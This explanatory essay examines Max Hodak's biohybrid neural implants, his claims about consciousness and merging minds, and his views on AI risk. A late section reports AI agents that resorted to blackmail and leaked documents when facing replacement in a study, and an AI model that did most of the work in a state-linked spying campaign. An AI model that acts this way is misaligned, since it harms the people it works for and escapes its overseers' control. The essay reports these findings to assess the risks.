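The published evidence is much more modest than the design. *Optogenetic stimulation of a cortical biohybrid implant guides goal directed behavior*, by Brown, Zappitelli and colleagues, describes an early version that Science tested in mice. Each implant held about 90,000 neurons in microscopic wells under a glass window. The neurons came from mouse embryos of the same inbred strain, so the team needed neither stem cells nor immune editing. Three weeks after surgery, about half the wells contained living, glowing neurons.

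The team then trained the mice to poke their noses into one port if a light had just activated the graft and another if it hadn't. Five of nine mice learned the task within three weeks. None of the eight control mice did, whether they had empty implants or neurons that didn't respond to light. The mice therefore used the graft, probably through synapses, though Brown and colleagues couldn't rule out other routes. The best mouse took in 0.7 bits per second. One light shone on the whole graft, so the experiment tested a single yes-or-no signal. It didn't test reading from the brain with electrodes. The paper also reports nothing on pruning, for which the evidence is what Hodak has said and shown on stage.

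Pruning is Hodak's reply to the main scientific objection. Kaszás and colleagues agree that growing fibres into the brain is a promising way around the limits of wires, but they argue that nobody knows how to guide those fibres to the right cells, and that the necessary biology is probably several decades from practical use. Hodak thinks engineers may not have to guide the fibres, because the signals in the device could determine which connections last. If his mouse results hold up, that would solve much of the problem, but he needs to show that the surviving connections carry distinct, usable information.

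Earlier work gives some reason for caution. Science Corporation's essay says the first purpose-built BCI in a patient, in 1996, was a glass cone that neurons grew into, and adds, "And it worked!" Kaszás and colleagues write that it worked inconsistently from patient to patient and that US regulators eventually withdrew approval for further procedures. The essay also says that when doctors transplanted neural tissue into patients, it often survived and integrated, but usually nothing noticeable changed. This is encouraging about safety, but it also means that transplanted cells can integrate without giving the patient any new ability.

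Hodak says mouse, monkey and human neurons behave differently, so his team has to redo much of the work for each species. He told Y Combinator that biohybrid devices will be harder to deploy than other implants, and that only the most demanding uses will need them. If the graft dies, he hopes the patient will return to their condition before the implant.

Hodak's estimate of when the first person will receive a graft has changed. In February 2025 he expected it around 2030. At the Abundance Summit that spring he said a possible collaboration could make it much sooner, almost certainly in someone who had had a stroke. In April 2026 Science recruited Murat Günel, head of neurosurgery at Yale, to lead its first American trials. The Next Web (2026) reported that these could begin in 2027, with a pea-sized sensor of 520 electrodes resting on the brain during surgery the patient already needs.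 This sensor only records, and according to StrictlyVC's *Some OpenAI Investors Are Nervous About the Company's Direction*, the lab-grown neurons will come "eventually". A trial in 2027 would be a first step for the electronics, but it wouldn't fulfil either of Hodak's predictions about grafts.

### Could two brains become one mind?

Hodak wants this much bandwidth mainly because of the binding problem. When a bluebird flies past, one part of the brain handles its colour, another its movement and another its song, yet a person experiences one bird. Nobody knows how this happens, and Hodak doesn't claim to, but he thinks the brain's wiring offers a clue. Each hemisphere processes half of the visual field, and the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, joins the two. "Binding happens across that cable", he told Arena, "and that cable is just electrical pulses."

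Two people in conversation also link their brains, in a sense, since one person's words set off related activity in the other's head, but they remain two people. Hodak suspects that two experiences become one at some threshold between the bandwidth of a conversation and that of the corpus callosum. He guesses that the corpus callosum carries "only tens of megabits", presumably per second, but doesn't say how he got that figure. It is over a million times what motor decoding achieves today. In *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, he said that understanding binding would let engineers add a "third hemisphere", possibly within a decade.

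His first piece of evidence is split-brain patients. Surgeons used to cut the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In some experiments afterwards, each hemisphere seemed to respond as a separate agent. If cutting that connection turns one mind into two, connecting two brains might join their minds.

But Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned the first half of that argument in the journal Brain in 2017. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut. On the classic account, each hand should respond only to things on its own side. Instead, both patients could report shapes anywhere in view, with either hand or in speech, but they couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had split perception but left a single consciousness. Lukas Volz and Michael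 Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres could have exchanged information through small movements or through connections deeper in the brain.

If Pinto's team is right, a unified mind doesn't need the corpus callosum, and an artificial one between two people might let them share information without merging their minds. Tyler Santander and colleagues reported a result in 2025 that helps Hodak's case. A patient who kept only about a centimetre of the corpus callosum showed none of the usual signs of a split brain. So the hemispheres may need far fewer than 200 million fibres to work together, though they might work together without sharing one experience.

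Hodak also cites as evidence Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the other's. They can reportedly see through each other's eyes to some degree and coordinate without speaking. Hodak told Arena that their case "really reduces [consciousness] to a classical electronic device".

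The published evidence is too thin for that. Much of what people know about the twins comes from their family, a documentary and journalism. Susan Dominus wrote in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that when the twins were two, a doctor covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light into Tatiana's, and electrodes on Krista's scalp picked up a response. This shows that a signal crossed, but not what Krista experienced. There seems to be no published controlled study of the twins' shared perception.

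Hodak is more careful in his longer account to Y Combinator, where he says that the twins each seem to have their own inner voice and don't mistake the other's thoughts for their own. He wonders whether one twin's sight appears to the other as an extra field of view, and whether the bridge only passes information or binds their experience together. The separate inner voices suggest that two people can share sensations through a biological link and still remain two people.

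The twins' brains also developed while connected. Hodak told Y Combinator about people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults and could not make sense of the flood of new visual information. Two adults who linked their brains might have the same trouble.

### Seeing for oneself

Hodak thinks ordinary experiments may never settle what consciousness is. If an animal responds to a light, a scientist can always explain the response as information processing without mentioning experience. Perhaps no instrument can detect experience from outside. In that case, the only way to confirm a theory would be to use it to change one's own experience.

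Hodak proposes testing a theory by using it to create a new sense. Human senses only register what reaches the body, so nobody directly perceives the direction and strength of a field at every point across a room. Suppose engineers used the theory to work out how to feed readings from remote sensors into the brain so that a person perceived the whole field at once. If it worked, Hodak says, the person would know they had experienced something they could not have experienced any other way, and could use the new sense without effort. He would take this as proof that the theory was partly right.

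A successful new sense would prove that the device worked, but not which theory of consciousness is right. In 2005 Saskia Nagel and colleagues gave volunteers a belt that always vibrated on the side facing north, and after wearing it for weeks some said that their sense of space had changed. Rival theories are all compatible with this result. One popular theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and another that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts affect one another. A new sense could involve both. It would help decide between the theories only if one of them predicted in advance some feature of the experience that the others rule out.

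The person with the implant may be certain, but everyone else has only their report, which is the kind of evidence Hodak wanted to get beyond. Reports can still be useful. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment on 256 people in which supporters of the two theories had agreed on opposing predictions beforehand. The brain recordings contradicted some of each side's predictions. Outside measurement can therefore help narrow down the theories, even if it never shows what an experience is like.

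### Surviving in someone else's brain

Hodak told Eagleman that he wouldn't feel any better about dying of cancer if a machine scanned his brain, destroying it, and ran a perfect simulation of it on a computer. The copy would remember being him and carry on his plans, but he would be gone, much as if his friends had outlived him. He says his friends split evenly whenever he raises the question. Some care that their personality and influence continue, while others, like Hodak, would accept changes to their personality as long as their experience never stopped.

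That preference shapes his route to substrate independence, the idea that a mind could run on something other than the brain it began in. Moving a mind to silicon would first require new physics, which he estimates would earn several Nobel prizes. Arena reports that he worries an upload made without that physics might be intelligent but feel nothing, and that nobody could tell. Moving to another living brain avoids the problem because brains are already known to support consciousness.

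Hodak imagines that the first users will be long-married couples in which one partner is dying. They would connect their brains for perhaps the last year of that partner's life, and memories and habits would gradually spread across both. He points out that couples already store memories in each other when one relies on the other to remember something. If the link made them a single mind, the death of one brain would be like "a stroke that you recover from". The survivor would be a blend of the two, a drawback Hodak accepts.

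Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy in children, who grow up as recognisably themselves. But the remaining hemisphere developed alongside the other and was always part of the same person. In Hodak's scenario, the remaining brain belonged to somebody else for decades. Even if the couple had shared one experience for a year, most of what remained might be the spouse with some extra memories.

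The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is that a person's memories, intentions and character continue, and that a good enough copy would preserve them. On that view, Hodak has no reason to prefer a spouse's brain to an accurate upload, which would keep far more of the dying person.

Sleep is a problem for Hodak's own view. He concedes that people lose consciousness every night, and says only that this doesn't make uploading more appealing. But if a person can survive a complete break in experience, as they do under general anaesthesia, then survival can't depend on an unbroken stream of experience. The obvious alternative is that it depends on keeping the same brain, which the dying spouse would lose.

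## What Hodak says about AI and its risks

Hodak told Y Combinator that Musk saw where AI was heading much earlier and more clearly than most people, and concluded that it couldn't remain "a separate thing from humanity" and that people would have to upgrade themselves or get left behind. Hodak thinks natural history gives some basis for the worry, because humans dominate the planet and keep their closest living relatives "in glass boxes so they don't go extinct".

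Musk gave much the same reason in 2017, when Tim Urban interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Musk said that people who didn't merge with AI might end up like house cats. He also didn't want digital superintelligence to arrive too long before a working brain interface. He expected healthy people to be able to use such a device in eight to ten years, or by 2027 at the latest, but Neuralink has so far implanted its device only in patients.

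According to Fortune, Musk sees medical use as a first step towards giving healthy people superpowers. Hodak expects implants to spread by a similar route, but he calls the idea that BCIs exist to merge humans with machines a "meme". He grants that there is something to the idea, but thinks the more immediate story is about health and longer life. He sees AI and BCIs as "parallel but very distinct stories", with AI leading to superintelligent machines and BCIs to conscious ones.

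Hodak expects that once engineers understand how the brain produces experience, there will be machines that are both superintelligent and conscious, and people will join these machines through very high-bandwidth connections. He has kept the idea of merging but put it after a scientific breakthrough that nobody has made. That order is a problem for anyone who shares Musk's purpose, because Musk needed the interface to come first.

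### Do brains and AI models represent the world alike?

Hodak is confident that engineers can connect brains to AI because of how each represents information. He told Y Combinator that inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising things, contains a map of objects. Each point on the map is a long list of numbers that represents an object, such as a vase, the Eiffel Tower or a zebra. Tan said this sounded like latent space, the internal space in which an AI model arranges what it has learned, and Hodak agreed. Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues had reported such a map in monkeys in 2020. They found it using an AI image model, whose dimensions for sorting objects also described the layout of the monkeys' cells.

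Hodak says that ten years ago he and his colleagues expected AI researchers to learn from neuroscience, but that neuroscientists have mostly learned from AI instead. On stage with "Alex", in *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, he cited a paper on the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues treat pictures and text as different shadows of the same world, and argue that models trained on either will converge on the same description of it.

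To test this, Huh and colleagues gave captioned pictures to vision models and the captions alone to language models. For each item, they checked which other items each model placed closest to it and counted how many of these neighbours two models shared. The better a language model was at language, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete agreement, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Hodak presents convergence as an established "empirical finding", but Huh and colleagues found only a trend in that direction.

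Work from 2025 mostly strengthened the case. Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the embeddings of different text models, which are the lists of numbers the models assign to pieces of text, without any matched pairs to learn from. That could only work if the models arranged texts in similar ways. Adrien Doerig and colleagues found that a language model's embeddings of photo captions predicted activity in the visual areas of people who viewed the photos in a brain scanner, even though the model had only processed text.

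Hodak told "Alex" that convergence looks like a physical fact about large models, but other results, from Joséphine Raugel and colleagues, suggest that it also depends on training a model on roughly what a person sees. They trained image models that differed in size, length of training and type of picture. Models came closer to human brain activity when they were larger, trained for longer, or trained on the kinds of scene people see rather than on satellite or microscope images.

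In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common similarity scores rise with a model's size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall layout disappeared, though models still matched in which items were neighbours. For example, two models may both put a zebra next to a horse but have quite different overall layouts.

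Hodak uses the similarity to brains to dismiss the description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Hodak told Y Combinator that people who still talk this way "just don't know what they're talking about". He is right that the models do more than stitch words together, but their similarity to brains is weak evidence of this, since a model might pick up human categories because people wrote its training text.

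An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues is more convincing. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Neither the Othello result nor the brain comparisons settle the harder question of whether a language model means anything by its words.

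These ideas are useful for implants because software could translate recorded brain activity, which Hodak calls "just another latent", into the latent space of an AI model. Researchers already do this with brain scans. A volunteer looks at thousands of pictures, and a program learns which patterns of brain activity go with each picture's embedding. The program can then predict a new picture's embedding from the volunteer's brain activity, and another model turns that embedding into words or an image. Doerig's team produced captions this way. In 2024 Paul Scotti and colleagues cut the scanning time needed for a new person from about 40 hours to one by first training on other people's brain activity.

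So Hodak has good grounds for thinking that software can translate perception. There is much less evidence that it can translate plans, beliefs and values, which matter more to anyone hoping to merge with an AI. Sending a translated signal into the brain is also harder than reading one out, because the signal has to reach the right neurons and today's electrodes aren't selective enough.

### Intelligence without experience

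Even a perfect match between representations wouldn't show that an AI model feels anything. Hodak told Eagleman that he strongly suspects intelligence and consciousness are independent, so that a being could have experiences without doing anything clever and a machine could behave very cleverly without experiencing anything. If he is right, no exam or conversation can establish whether an AI system is conscious. He told Arena Magazine that it is "not clear to what degree LLMs [large language models] are conscious".

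On this view, people could unknowingly mistreat a machine that feels, or give up their own place to machines that don't. Consciousness is also the wrong test of danger, because a machine needs only capable behaviour to do harm.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, agrees with Hodak that intelligence doesn't imply consciousness, but doubts that engineers can build a conscious machine out of computation. Hodak says "the brain is a computer" can be taken almost literally, which Seth thinks mistakes a metaphor for reality. Seth argues that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of, the way software can be separated from the machine it runs on. A simulated brain might therefore not be conscious, just as a simulated storm isn't wet, and consciousness may depend on being alive.

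Seth can't yet say which property of living tissue would matter, just as Hodak can't say what the missing physics is. Their views are closer in practice than they sound, since Hodak also thinks a conscious silicon machine needs a major breakthrough, and his implant uses living neurons. If Seth is right, added neurons might still extend a person's experience. An AI connected to them would supply information and skill, but only the person would experience anything.

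### How soon, and how dangerous

In the talk released by Moonshots Podcast, Hodak said that AGI and ASI are "definitely happening". AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever a person can, and ASI, artificial superintelligence, means AI that far exceeds people. He has said repeatedly that AI is still not "priced in", and he told Scientific American that it is opening up a future as far beyond the present as the present is beyond preindustrial society.

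He is much vaguer about dates. In February 2025 he told Eagleman that he had an "event horizon" between 2030 and 2035, beyond which he couldn't see. He repeated the range that spring, and by March 2026 he put the horizon at 2035. This is hard to check because it isn't tied to any particular event. He has still made predictions that reach past it, such as a brain connection as fast as the corpus callosum in less than twenty years. The most concrete picture he has offered is the animated series *Pantheon*, about people whose minds have been uploaded to computers. He called it the best fictional depiction he had seen of how the next fifteen years or so might go.

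When Tan asked about the next ten or twenty years, Hodak also gave his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, as "not zero, but it's not 50%" and "well below that". That could mean 2% or 25%, and he didn't say what would count as a catastrophe or by when. He said he was generally optimistic, because intelligence will become widely available to people with the agency to use it. Many AI researchers would give a similar answer. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, and the median estimate of the probability that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%.

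Hodak has said very little in public about AI regulation or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. His conversation with Benet, released on 5 May 2026, lasts almost two hours, but none of its listed chapters is about either subject. The same is true of the live Core Memory recording, although Vance describes it as mostly about the merger of humans and machines. Coverage of TechCrunch Disrupt focused on PRIMA. The regulation Hodak complains about in Scientific American is medical. He says patients can wait years for treatments that researchers already have clear evidence are worth trying.

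### Will people stay in charge?

At the Abundance Summit in 2025, Hodak suggested that AI might remain under human direction. He thinks transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are "a pretty good explanation for cortex" but need some further part before they have agency that is "interesting or dangerous". Developers were already running models in loops, with each step leading to the next, but a human still supplied the prompt. So, Hodak said, "it might be that the agency remains with the humans".

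That is less convincing now than when he said it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people stepping in at only a few points. The hackers kept agency in that they chose the targets and could stop the campaign. But Claude made many of the decisions in between, which nobody had written into a prompt.

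Agents can also do things their users would never have asked for. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models harmless business goals and access to email at fictional companies. When a model read that it was about to be replaced, or that the company's plans conflicted with its goal, it sometimes used blackmail or leaked confidential documents. This shows that a person can write an agent's prompt and still not control what the agent does. It doesn't show how often this would happen in real offices, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other options.

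### Would merging make people safer?

Hodak hasn't committed himself to Musk's answer. At the Abundance Summit, somebody asked whether merging was "the only way through", and the reply was "I don't know". The reply is probably Hodak's, but the transcript has no speaker labels, so it could be from the host, Peter Diamandis. Hodak expects people who connect themselves to have a huge advantage over other people, which is different from being safe from AI.

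The human may be the slow part of any joint system with an AI. By Hodak's figures, human attention handles about 10 bits per second, and a faster implant wouldn't change that. If an AI has to wait for its human partner to understand and approve each step, a rival that doesn't wait will get more done, and people will be under pressure to approve steps without checking them. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. Adding AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. None of these people had implants, but an implant that only speeds up communication wouldn't improve their judgement about when to overrule the AI.

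A connection also doesn't give an AI its user's goals. Two people can talk all day and still want different things, and a faster channel would mainly let them influence each other more quickly. Hodak says that a device controlling all the signals into the brain would control what a person takes to be real. That would be a serious vulnerability if the device connected the person to a badly aligned AI. The problem would go away only if the human and the AI became a single mind with a single set of goals. That would require solving the binding problem and, if Seth is right, might be impossible with a digital machine.

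In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. The first human trials of Science's brain sensor could begin that year, according to The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026). But the sensor only records brain activity, and Hodak doesn't expect healthy people to have brain surgery soon. Even if the scenario is wrong by several years, AI would probably still overtake the best researchers before healthy people get brain implants.

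AI will probably speed up neuroscience too, as defenders of merging can point out, particularly in designing devices and decoding signals. But grafted neurons take weeks to grow and connect, and surgeons have to follow patients for years to learn whether an implant is safe. Hodak himself complains about medical regulators, which suggests that much of the delay comes after the scientific work is done.

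Others argue that people have no better choice. Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, points to the market forces driving AI and wants humans to become superintelligent too. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has called brain-enhancing technology essential to avoiding an AI dystopia. These arguments support enhancing human judgement more than connecting people to AI. If Hodak's added patches of cortex made people wiser or harder to fool, those people could supervise AI better without merging with it. No such patch exists yet, so it can't replace work on making AI itself safe.

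Merging with AI looks more plausible if AI development slows down, and Musk's original plan depended on superintelligence not arriving too early. A long enough delay would give implants time to catch up, but most of the safety would then come from the delay.
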